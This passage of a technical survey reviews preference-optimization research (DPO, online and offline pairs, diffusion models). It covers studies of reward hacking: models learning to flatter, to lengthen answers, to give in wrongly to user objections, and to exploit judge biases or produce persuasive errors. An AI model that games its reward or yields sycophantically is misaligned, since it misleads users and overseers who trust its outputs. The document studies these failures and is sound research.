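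The difference between chosen and rejected responses can also teach a behavior nobody intended. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions that they answered correctly, then had the user object. The fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training only on the pairs of Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B responses gave 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs gave 0.6%. Qwen3 32B gives in to such objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, and Olmo apparently learned this difference from ordinary-looking responses. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples contain a factual correction by the user, and none shows the model giving in wrongly.

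Across 15 students trained on different pairs of writers, the log of the ratio between the two writers' rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates. Tulu 3's own DPO stage had slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues replaced that stage's responses with the Qwen pairs, the rate more than doubled. So the source does matter, at least for behavior that a recipe's benchmarks don't measure. Neither Geng and colleagues' averages nor Olmo 3's would have shown this change.

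### Recipes from 2026 and what developers disclose

Some developers have returned to fresh samples. *Ministral 3* (2026), on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the French company Mistral, describes a form of online DPO in which a reward model estimates the probability that each response is better. The loss weights both responses by these probabilities instead of treating one as the certain winner. Mistral reports that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO. It was particularly useful against responses that never end, because a response automatically counts as the worse one if the policy falls into a loop while sampling it. A fixed dataset of other models' responses would be unlikely to contain the policy's own loops.

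*Apertus 1.5* (2026) took the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data, discarded the responses, including those from Qwen, and ran online DPO on its own models' responses instead. The 70-billion-parameter model, but not the 8-billion one, first went through a round of offline DPO.

*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that varies by task. For writing, a reward model scored sampled responses. For instruction following, people constructed and labeled the pairs. For safety, the developers compared human-written refusals with refusals that the model wrote under a special system prompt, and used the model's refusals as the chosen responses.

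It is much harder to tell where the preference pairs for the most capable models came from. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write in *When Data Is the Algorithm* that the pairs for most frontier models are undisclosed. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that included models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found no released post-training data for any of them. A developer can describe the source of its data without releasing it, as Meta did for the responses used to train Llama 3.1, but outsiders cannot check such a description or work out what share of the pairs it covers.

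### Time, money and old samples

Fixed pairs take little computation to reuse. The reference model's probabilities for them never change, so Lambert and colleagues computed these once and removed the reference model from memory. In their comparison, DPO on fixed pairs took about 4 hours on one machine, while PPO took about 28 hours on two and scored similarly. Preparing the pairs can be expensive. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for Tulu 3 cost about $10,000. Their method avoids that expense, and its small models needed about 6% as much computation to generate responses.

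The time needed to generate fresh samples depends mostly on their length. When Lambert and colleagues trained a 405-billion-parameter Tulu model with reinforcement learning, responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, and each cycle took about 550 seconds for generation and 1,500 seconds for training. Olmo 3's reasoning responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses and 8 did the training, but those 8 still spent 75% of their time waiting for responses. Online DPO would have the same bottleneck with responses of that length.

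Ettinger and colleagues made generation up to four times faster, without losing accuracy, by letting samples go slightly stale. The machines that generate responses receive new weights without stopping, so a response can begin under one version of the policy and end under the next. The result is consistent with Tang and colleagues' finding that lightly shuffling the samples in an online run does no harm.

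Labeling also adds a delay, because human comparisons collected over a week describe a model that may have changed by the time the trainer uses them. An automatic judge can keep up, but the developer has to accept its errors. In their online DPO trial, Lambert and colleagues replaced the original method's language-model judge with a trained reward model because the reward model scaled better.

### Reading a recipe as evidence

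A published recipe can show that a source of responses is workable at scale, but not that the source caused the gain. A Tulu model with 405 billion parameters was trained on a mix of its own and other models' responses, Olmo 3 entirely on other models' responses, and Ministral 3 and Apertus 1.5 on freshly generated pairs. Djuhera and colleagues trained a Llama and a Qwen model on several public datasets with the same settings. Training on Tulu 3's data instead of UltraFeedback raised scores by 2.6 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. Llama's larger gain is consistent with a benefit from having some of the responses written by a closely related model. But Tulu 3's data also has several times as many pairs, responses from newer models, and different prompts, and any of these could explain the result.

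Published recipes provide even less evidence about rare harms. The 405-billion-parameter Tulu model's average on six safety benchmarks fell from 87.7 to 85.5 after DPO, then rose to 86.7 after reinforcement learning. These averages, like the benchmarks in the controlled comparisons, would not show a change in an answer that the model gives once in a million responses.

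## Experiments on reward hacking

A policy can get worse while its training score improves, and how this happens depends on how the pairs are collected. If the pairs are fixed before training, the loss compares only the responses in the dataset, so training can move probability to other responses that no judge has rated. If new pairs are sampled from the policy during training, a judge rates its current responses, but training then rewards the policy for anything the judge overrates.

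A small error in the reward model can have a large effect. Suppose 1% of a model's responses open with flattery, and the reward model scores these 1 point too high. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of flattery by e¹⁰, about 22,000, so 99.6% of its responses open with flattery.

Refreshing the labels helps with the first problem, because a judge can reject bad responses once they become common. It helps with the second only if the new labels come from a better judge. If the same flawed reward model supplies the labels, each new batch adds more pairs in which the flattering response is chosen.

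### Labels gathered only at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example of reward hacking. The researchers used RLHF to train simulated robots and Atari players, fitting a reward predictor to comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They normally gathered new comparisons throughout training, but in one experiment they gathered them only at the beginning. Some of the resulting Pong players learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

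Human error cannot explain this, because a program labeled the clips using the true game score. The policy was also learning from its own fresh play, so only the labels were out of date. An untrained Pong player loses many points and wins few, so the early clips probably taught the predictor more about losing than about winning. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the predictor had captured only part of the true reward, and that feedback must continue during training.

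### Overoptimization with fixed pairs

DPO has no separate reward predictor, but it can fail in a similar way to methods that use one. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts from a fixed set of comparisons. They trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset at four points during the first pass through the data and again at its end.

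As the KL divergence from the reference model grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Runs with a weak constraint on the divergence did best after training on only 25% of the data, then got worse. The smallest model moved farthest from the reference and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

A formula from earlier work on RLHF fits these curves well:

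R(d) = d × (a − b ln d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

In the RLHF version, R is the true reward gained, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at some value of the distance d and falls to zero at about 2.7 times that value, where the KL divergence is 7.4 times as large as at the peak. A quadratic in d fits the win rates about equally well, so the evidence supports the hump shape more than this particular formula.

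The usual training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, neither the DPO loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs correlated much with the win rate. To find where the win rate peaks, a developer has to generate responses and have a person or an automated judge evaluate them.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to responses outside the data, which the loss doesn't control. They tested this by training a small recurrent network, which chose among three actions at each step, on a single preference pair. All three losses made the sequences in the pair less probable and gave substantial probability to some sequences outside the data. This shows that such a shift can happen, but not that it caused the decline in the summaries.

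Longer answers are only part of the problem. The weaker models relied more on length, but a length penalty did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

### Reweighting the fixed pairs

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a more specific explanation. At the start of training, the DPO loss behaves like the sum of two terms. One widens the gap between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, and the other penalizes the square of that gap. If the current policy generates the pairs, the squared term acts like a KL penalty on the policy. If the reference model generated them, this is true only while the policy stays close to the reference. Farther away, the squared term can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and shift it to responses outside the data.

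Their remedy multiplies each pair's loss by

w = [π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] × [π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)]

with a cap on w so that a few pairs do not dominate. This estimates what the loss would be on pairs from the current policy, without drawing new samples.

In the earlier worked example, a pair with log-ratios of +2 and −3 had the same DPO loss as a pair with −1 and −6, but the first pair's weight is e⁻¹ (about 0.37) and the second's is e⁻⁷ (about 0.0009). A pair whose responses the policy has become much less likely to produce therefore has almost no effect on training.

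In summarization runs with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and β = 0.01, most of the other methods peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The reweighted version improved or held steady over two passes and stopped at a KL divergence of about 30. On dialogue, GPT-4 preferred the reweighted version's responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO's.

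Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The analogy fits because reweighting cannot add information about responses missing from the dataset. The derivation also assumes that the reference model generated the pairs, but it did not generate those in the dialogue data.

In the dialogue experiments, the measured effect of the length penalty also depended on the evaluator. According to a trained reward model, DPO with the penalty won 83.9% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 81.8%, so a developer with only the reward model would have concluded that the penalty helped. According to GPT-4, DPO with the penalty won only 58.0%, 13 points less than ordinary DPO.

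### A learned judge in online training

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) treated a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true judge and compared it with a learned imitation. The true judge labeled pairs of responses written by fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and the researchers fitted a second reward model to those labels. The offline runs learned directly from the labeled responses, while the online runs scored fresh responses with either the true judge or the learned one. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, according to the true judge. RPO is a loss that uses how much better one response is, as well as which is better.

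| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 71.6% | 82.2% |
| Offline RPO | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Online RPO, true judge | 77.9% | 85.5% |
| Online RPO, learned judge | 58.5% | 52.2% |

Fresh responses helped when the true judge scored them. When the learned judge scored them instead, the 70-billion-parameter model barely improved on its starting point, and during training the learned judge's scores kept rising while the true judge's scores fell. The 52.2% figure is also favorable, because the researchers used the true judge to pick the best checkpoint.

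This seems to conflict with the results from Swamy and colleagues, in which online DPO with a learned reward model beat offline DPO. The range of training pairs may explain the difference. In the NVIDIA experiment, the starting model wrote all the responses, so the learned judge was trained on only one model's style and mistakes. Online DPO's advantage in the Swamy experiments also shrank when a single model wrote all the pairs. Self-generated pairs may suit the policy at the start but be poor training data for a reward model that has to score what the policy writes later.

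Sun and colleagues suggest a compromise: a few offline rounds, each using new responses from the latest policy. They argue that hacking is much less likely when the policy is resampled fewer than ten times. Their experiments do not test this, because the true judge scored every round. Under that judge, three offline rounds reached a win rate of 92.2% and three online rounds 93.8%, so offline rounds can nearly match online training when there is no flawed judge to exploit. Testing the claim about hacking would require using a learned judge and varying how often the response-writing model is updated, as Lanchantin and colleagues did in their work on semi-online DPO.

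### Where the judge goes wrong

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, measured how a learned judge fails as the policy changes. They called a response unsupported if it contained a token that a model of the judge's training data would not produce at that point. Using a stronger reward model as the standard, they found that the learned judge picked the better response 75.9% of the time for supported responses and 58.1% of the time, not far above chance, for unsupported ones. The share of unsupported responses grew during training.

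Averaging several judges may not prevent reward hacking, because judges trained on similar data can all overrate the same unfamiliar responses. Dai and colleagues instead give tokens unsupported by the judge's training data the lowest possible value during reinforcement learning, which keeps the policy to responses that the judge scores more reliably. In their experiments, this prevented overoptimization better than the alternatives they tried. The method would also exclude good responses that are missing from the judge's data.

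A policy can exploit a judge's error only after producing the behavior that the judge overrates. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this by planting four biases in a judge, one at a time, on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit preferences for certain words and for self-praise on both datasets. It did not exploit a tone bias on one dataset or a format bias on the other. The paper suggests that these behaviors were too rare there for the policy to find them in the time available. A judge that appears sound in a short run can therefore still fail in a longer one.

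Reward models also develop biases of this kind without anyone planting them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five strong reward models and found problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). They also found biases toward the styles of particular models. When the responses in a pair come from different models, including in safety pairs, these biases could lead the reward model to favor style over quality. A small correction inside the reward model reduced the simpler biases without making it a worse judge overall, but worked poorly on others.

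Correcting the reward model once may not be enough, because the policy can find new errors. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically inspects training responses and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favor. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward score but eventually lowered results on outside benchmarks. The habits the reward model favored spread to most responses, and even to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model did not score. The changing penalties allowed longer training with better results, and they still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the habits they had found.

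### Cautious offline training before online training

Developers often run offline DPO before online training. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a larger β in the offline stage led to worse reward hacking in the online stage, even though a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model offline at three values of β, then trained each version online on arithmetic problems, with the average score of three small reward models as the reward. Their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 at β = 0.31 to 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38.

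They explain this by arguing that a large β makes the policy's responses less varied, that the reward models then disagree more about them, and that online training exploits the disagreement. Their measurements support only the increase in disagreement, which rose from 1.80 to 2.09 even though the responses moved slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The entropy of the policies' next-token choices, a measure of their variety, was almost the same in all three cases, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in their appendix implies that a larger β leaves entropy unchanged or raises it, which contradicts the main text.

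The damage measure is also hard to interpret. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward models' score and the arithmetic accuracy by their starting values, subtract the second ratio from the first, and add up only the positive differences. Most of the differences were negative, so accuracy had grown proportionally more than the reward models' score. In one run the difference reached −3 million, which could happen if accuracy started at zero and the formula divided by a tiny constant instead.

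The experiment also does not isolate the offline stage, because β also set the strength of the KL penalty online. With only three values of β, the results would fall in the reported order by chance one time in six. The result is a reason to test whether a cautious offline stage protects against later hacking, but it is weak evidence that caution makes hacking worse.

### Models that judge their own pairs

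Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used one model as both policy and judge, unlike the experiments described so far. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score a response. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of five, three times. The researchers averaged each response's scores, paired the best response with the worst and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. The improved model wrote and judged the responses for a second round.

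| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Average response length | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The model seems to have become better at both writing and judging, although it received no new human examples of judging. But the last column measures how well it judges human-written responses, not its own, which grew increasingly long. The model could get better at judging human-written responses and still overrate a habit in its own writing.

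Response length more than doubled, and the win rate was not corrected for length. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses may account for part of the gain, and leave open whether the method leads to reward hacking. They used Claude 2 to compare successive checkpoints and decide when to stop training, and GPT-4 to evaluate the final models. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers also preferred the later models by wider margins. These checks make it unlikely that the improvement existed only in the model's own judgments, but the blind comparison was small and people can favor longer answers too.

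Responses can also grow longer when a separate model judges them. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) ran three rounds of DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a 34-billion-parameter reward model as judge. Without a length penalty, the responses became about three times as long as GPT-4's, and the length-corrected win rate was only 12%, far below the uncorrected rate. Adding a penalty to the loss raised the corrected win rate to 50.5% with little growth in length. The penalty worked here, unlike in the experiments with fixed pairs, but it only addresses a bias that the developer already knows about.

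*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives a theory for a simpler kind of self-judging, in which a response's reward is its log-probability under the model. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With β = 1, the best policy under the KL-penalized objective squares the probabilities and rescales them, giving about 78%, 20% and 2%. A second round gives 94%, 6% and less than 0.1%. This self-reward therefore helps when the model's most likely answer is usually right, and makes the model more certain of its mistakes when that answer is wrong. It would also make a harmful answer rarer, but only if the answer was already unlikely.

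Later work has tried to make self-judging more reliable. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) trains a model so that its different internal measures of quality agree. This can remove contradictions, but measures from the same model can still be wrong in the same way.

A judge from a different model family is more independent, though not completely. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that policies trained against judges with no correct answer to check against learn to produce persuasive errors, which also fool judges from other model families. A second judge can catch mistakes peculiar to the first, but when a correct answer is available, comparing the output with it is a stronger safeguard than asking another model to judge it.

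### Human checks on the remedies

Most of these remedies have been tested only against another model's judgment.

| Remedy | Study | How the study measured quality |
|---|---|---|
| New labels throughout training | Christiano and colleagues | True reward in games and simulations |
| Length penalty with fixed pairs | Rafailov and colleagues | GPT-4 |
| Reweighted fixed pairs | Nguyen and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-4 |
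| Low value for unsupported tokens | Dai and colleagues | A stronger reward model |
| Penalties updated during training | Baldo and colleagues | Outside benchmarks |
| Length penalty in iterative DPO | *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* | Length-corrected win rate from a model judge |
| Early stopping by another model | Yuan and colleagues | GPT-4, and the researchers on 50 prompts |

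The game scores are the most reliable measure here because they define success in the task. For language, only Yuan and colleagues asked people to compare the results, and those people compared successive rounds of training, not runs with and without early stopping. In the summarization runs by Nguyen and colleagues, the same reward model labeled the training pairs and graded the results, so learning to exploit an error in that model would have counted as an improvement.

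## Experiments with image and video models

Most image and video generators are diffusion models. During pretraining, the trainer mixes a random amount of noise into a real image and has a network predict that noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, usually a few dozen times. Each noise level is called a timestep. Flow matching models, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, are similar, but their network predicts the direction from noise to image. For all these models, a preference pair consists of a prompt and two images or videos.

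### Comparing denoising errors

The DPO loss needs the probability of each response. A language model provides it as a product of token probabilities, but a diffusion model can reach the same image through countless sequences of noisy intermediate images, and nobody can add up the probabilities of them all. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on a substitute: a model that gives an image a high probability should also be good at predicting the noise in noisy copies of it. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, give a version of the loss that amounts to

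loss = −ln σ( β × T × ω(t) × [ (e_ref⁺ − e⁺) − (e_ref⁻ − e⁻) ] )

For each pair, the trainer picks a random timestep t, adds noise to both images, and has the policy and the reference model predict that noise. The policy's squared error is e⁺ on the chosen image and e⁻ on the rejected one, and the reference model's errors are e_ref⁺ and e_ref⁻. The term e_ref⁺ − e⁺ replaces the chosen response's log-ratio and is positive if the policy denoises the chosen image better than the reference model does. The other bracket does the same for the rejected image. T, the number of timesteps, appears because one timestep stands in for all of them, and ω(t) weights some noise levels more than others. Hu and colleagues set β to 5,000, far above the 0.1 common for language models, because here it multiplies very small differences in error.

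Suppose β × T × ω(t) is 1,000. If the policy's error falls by 0.0002 on the chosen image and rises by 0.0003 on the rejected one, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The loss is the same if the error rises by 0.0001 on the chosen image and by 0.0006 on the rejected one. As with language models, training can lower the loss while increasing the policy's error on both images.

### Pick-a-Pic and two kinds of mismatch

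Many of these experiments use Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset from Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023). Visitors to a web app typed a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The app then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the visitor chose again. The dataset's second version has 851,293 pairs for 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), a study of generators that need only a few steps.

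The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and variants of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Researchers often use the pairs to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generated none of them, although Dreamlike Photoreal is a fine-tuned version of it. For SDXL, some of the images come from closely related models, but none come from the model being trained as it changes. The pairs are therefore off-policy for both models. Knowing which model generated each image also helps predict the label, since users usually preferred Dreamlike Photoreal's images to those from Stable Diffusion 2.1.

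Generating both images in each pair with the current policy removes the first mismatch but leaves a second. Training adds fresh noise to the finished images, so the noisy versions in the loss differ from the ones the policy produced while generating them. The timesteps also differ, because training usually samples from the whole range while generation uses only a few.

In *Diffusion-APO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the mismatch in timesteps by training an image-to-video model at timesteps close to those that generation visits. They trained it offline on about 19,000 human-labeled pairs. Before training, 21% of the model's videos had visible distortions. Diffusion-DPO lowered the rate to 15%, and Diffusion-APO to 8% with a similar amount of computation. The timesteps may not account for the whole difference, because Diffusion-APO also combines five timesteps in each update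 to steady the training. The method changes which noise levels are used in training, but it still makes the noisy videos by adding random noise to finished ones.

### Fresh images and fixed pairs

Hu and colleagues compared online and offline training on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the online runs, the policy generated eight images per prompt, and five automatic scorers ranked them. Three of the scorers (PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward) predict human preferences, CLIP measures how well an image matches the prompt, and the Aesthetic Score rates visual appeal. The images with the best and worst average ranks became the chosen and rejected images. The offline runs used Pick-a-Pic's images and human labels. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each scorer rated the trained model's image higher than the original model's.

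| Training | PickScore | HPSv2 | CLIP | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 73.3 | 69.8 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 63.4 |
| Online DPO | 77.4 | 82.5 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 73.4 |
| Offline supervised fine-tuning | 73.4 | 80.7 | 56.3 | 74.9 | 71.7 |
| Online supervised fine-tuning | 40.4 | 46.6 | 55.0 | 53.2 | 59.3 |

Fresh images helped DPO and hurt supervised fine-tuning, which imitates only the chosen image. Hu and colleagues attribute this to image quality. To save time, they generated the training images in just 10 steps, so even the best of eight was often poor, and supervised fine-tuning taught the model to copy its flaws. DPO learns from the difference between two images, so flaws they share should largely cancel out. Geng and colleagues similarly found that, for language models, pairs of weak responses were useful as long as one was better than the other.

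The comparison between online and offline DPO is less clear, because the five scorers that labeled the online pairs also graded the results, and no people compared the images. Offline DPO learned from people's choices instead. It trailed online DPO by only about 4 points on PickScore, which Kirstain and colleagues had fitted to choices by Pick-a-Pic users, but by 19 points on ImageReward. Some of online DPO's lead may therefore come from training on the scorers' labels.

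Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in the appendix to *Flow-GRPO*, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with online and offline DPO under the same judge. In both versions, a model generated a group of images for each prompt, and the best and worst became a pair. The offline version generated every image with the pretrained model, while the online version updated the generating model every 40 steps. Online DPO scored higher. Since both versions began with self-generated pairs, the result shows a benefit from refreshing them, though the judge that labeled the images was again used to measure the outcome.

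### Mixed pairs and earlier versions of the policy

SPIN-Diffusion (2024) adapts SPIN to images. The preferred image comes from a dataset, and an earlier version of the model generates the rejected one. Hu and colleagues compared a published SPIN-Diffusion checkpoint with the original Stable Diffusion 1.5. The checkpoint's images had a higher Aesthetic Score on 85.4% of prompts but a higher CLIP score on only 44.7%, so they had become more attractive and slightly less faithful to the prompt. One possible explanation is that when the preferred image always comes from the dataset, the model can learn the look of that dataset along with whatever made people prefer an image. But the checkpoint's training also differed from that of the other models in many other ways, which could explain the result instead.

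Hu and colleagues propose Diff.-NPO, which uses fresh pairs but measures the policy's improvement half against the fixed reference model and half against the policy's previous version, rather than against the reference alone. Its average ImageReward score was 0.89, compared with 0.69 for online DPO. Relying almost entirely on the previous version gave 0.81. The researchers argue that the policy needs the reference model to keep it from drifting.

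The method's stated justification is that human preferences can be circular. People may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no Bradley-Terry model can represent. The experiments don't test this, because the judge puts the eight images for each prompt in a single order by average rank, which rules out circular preferences.

### Online and half-online pairs for video

Zhu and colleagues used fresh samples in a longer training process for a newer video model and had people assess the results. Each training stage started from the model produced by the previous one.

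In the online stage, the policy made two videos from the same prompt and starting image, and a vision-language model fine-tuned on human comparisons picked the better one. After 300 iterations, the share of distorted videos had fallen from 14.0% to 7.5%.

In the half-online stage, each pair contained one stored video and one fresh video from the policy. People had marked 18,000 of the stored videos as good matches for their prompts and 12,000 as bad ones. The fresh video became the rejected response if the stored one was marked good, and the chosen response if it was marked bad. Nobody compared the two, so a fresh video was rejected even when it was better than a good stored one. The stage still improved instruction following. In blind comparisons on 256 test cases, the new model won 86, lost 22 and tied the rest, while the distortion rate stayed at 7.5%.

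In the last stage before compressing the model, Zhu and colleagues ran offline DPO on 50,000 human-labeled pairs, which lowered the distortion rate to 5.0%. They say that people caught subtle flaws that the automatic judge missed. That is plausible, but they didn't try the stages in another order or use one stage's data in another, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from human labels and how much from more training. The results do show that fixed pairs can still help after online training has removed the most common errors.

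A video generator can avoid distortions by hardly moving anything, and a judge that checks only for distortions will reward this. To prevent this, the researchers made about 10,000 extra training pairs for their judge, in which an artificially slowed video ranked below a normal one of the same image quality.

### A model that labels its own images

*SAIL*, by He, Fu and colleagues (2026), describes a way for image models to judge their own outputs. The researchers first trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human-labeled pairs, about 6% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The model then generated eight images for each new prompt and scored them itself. The score, which is the reward implied by the Diffusion-DPO loss, measures how much better the current model denoises an image than the reference model does, averaged over 10 random draws of noise. The researchers paired the best and worst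 images for each prompt, and they mixed these pairs with the original human-labeled ones before each round of training.

| Training | Human-labeled pairs | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.62 | −0.013 | 26.21 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the human pairs | 50,000 | 20.80 | 0.072 | 26.38 |
| After one self-labeled round | 50,000 | 20.89 | 0.114 | 26.49 |
| After two | 50,000 | 20.95 | 0.173 | 26.65 |
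| After three | 50,000 | 21.00 | 0.233 | 26.75 |
| Diffusion-DPO on the whole dataset | About 800,000 | 21.07 | 0.206 | 26.57 |

After three rounds, the model scored higher than Diffusion-DPO trained on the whole dataset by ImageReward and HPSv2, but not by PickScore. These scorers were not used to label the pairs, so the gains are more convincing than a rise in the model's own score would be. On another set of prompts, a fourth round slightly lowered PickScore and ImageReward, which suggests the gains were running out.

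The human pairs remained important after the first round. When He and colleagues left them out of the second round, images from different seeds became alike, and the model's confidence in its own choices sometimes rose above 90% while its judging accuracy declined. Among the outside scores, PickScore fell only slightly from the first round, from 20.89 to 20.86, and ImageReward and HPSv2 still rose, though by less than with the human pairs.

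For one round, He and colleagues also labeled the pairs with the Aesthetic Score instead of the model's own judgment. This raised the Aesthetic Score more than self-labeling did, but HPSv2 fell slightly below its level before the round. Both versions trained on self-generated images, so the difference came from the labeling method.

### Reward hacking and loss of variety

Liu and colleagues' main method, Flow-GRPO, adapts GRPO to flow matching models, with groups of 24 images per prompt. These models normally produce the same image from the same starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds more noise at each step of generation to let the policy explore. The updates use the noisy images the policy passed through, so the method avoids both the first and second mismatches.

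In one set of experiments, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on three tasks: GenEval, in which an object detector checks the number, color and position of objects; drawing a given text legibly; and raising PickScore. Each task was run with and without a KL penalty. Image quality was also measured on a separate set of prompts to look for reward hacking, using scorers such as DeQA, which rates visual defects.

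| Training | Task score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval, no penalty | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval, KL penalty | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Text, no penalty | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Text, KL penalty | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore, no penalty | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore, KL penalty | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

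Without the penalty, the model learned to place objects correctly and to write legibly, but its other images got worse. The penalty prevented most of this decline and barely lowered the task score, although training took longer. Liu and colleagues conclude that very little reward hacking occurred with the penalty.

Later work gives reasons to doubt that conclusion. *GDRO* (2026) reports that a model trained with Flow-GRPO to draw text can get a perfect reward by letting the text dominate the image, which then has less detail and follows the rest of the prompt less closely. The quality scorers may also miss defects. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of generated images in which one image had obvious defects, such as duplicated limbs, and the other had none. DeQA scored the clean image higher in 51%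 of the pairs, no better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, and the Aesthetic Score in only 42%.

Hong and colleagues also trained Janus-Pro, which generates images as tokens rather than by diffusion, with several rewards separately and in combination. A reward for human preference led to garish colors, and a reward based on an object detector led to plain scenes. Distorted and merged objects appeared with every reward they tried. Supplementing the human-preference reward with a judge built to spot these defects raised a realism score from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the score for visual appeal from 0.61 to 0.55.

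Scores for individual images can't reveal a loss of variety. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, every quality measure rose, but different seeds gave nearly identical images in a single style. They found that the penalty prevented this collapse, though later work suggests that some variety disappears anyway. Zhang and Liu argue in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) that variety should fall wherever the success rate rises, because training makes seeds that used to fail produce near-copies of successful images. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that after the same base model was trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, recall was low, at about 0.12 with one reward and 0.04 with another. Recall measures how much of a reference set's range of images a model still covers.

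Entropy, a common measure of variety for language models, doesn't detect this. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) points out that the policy's entropy stays constant while the images become alike. It stays constant because it depends only on the amount of noise at each step, which the trainer fixes. Training can still change the network so that many different starting points lead to the same image.

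*DiverseGRPO* (2025) argues that most successors to Flow-GRPO have focused on efficiency and overlooked this collapse. The KL penalty is still useful against other kinds of hacking. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) found that, when training with several rewards at once, a moderate penalty reduced early hacking of the secondary rewards and improved the final result on the main one.

### Images the model seldom or never produces

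Training on fresh samples seems unable to teach a model about images it never makes. If each image generated has probability p of being a certain kind, a group of 24 contains none of that kind with probability (1 − p)²⁴, which is 1.5% when p is 0.16 and 97.6% when p is 0.001.

Zhang and Liu tested how far this limit holds by generating 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts before and after training a model with Flow-GRPO. For four of GenEval's six skills, such as counting and color, the original model already solved nearly every prompt at least once in 32 attempts, and training mainly made it succeed more often. But the original model never solved 31 of the 100 prompts about spatial relations, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", while the trained model solved those 31 on 93% of attempts. None of the 553 prompts had appeared in training.

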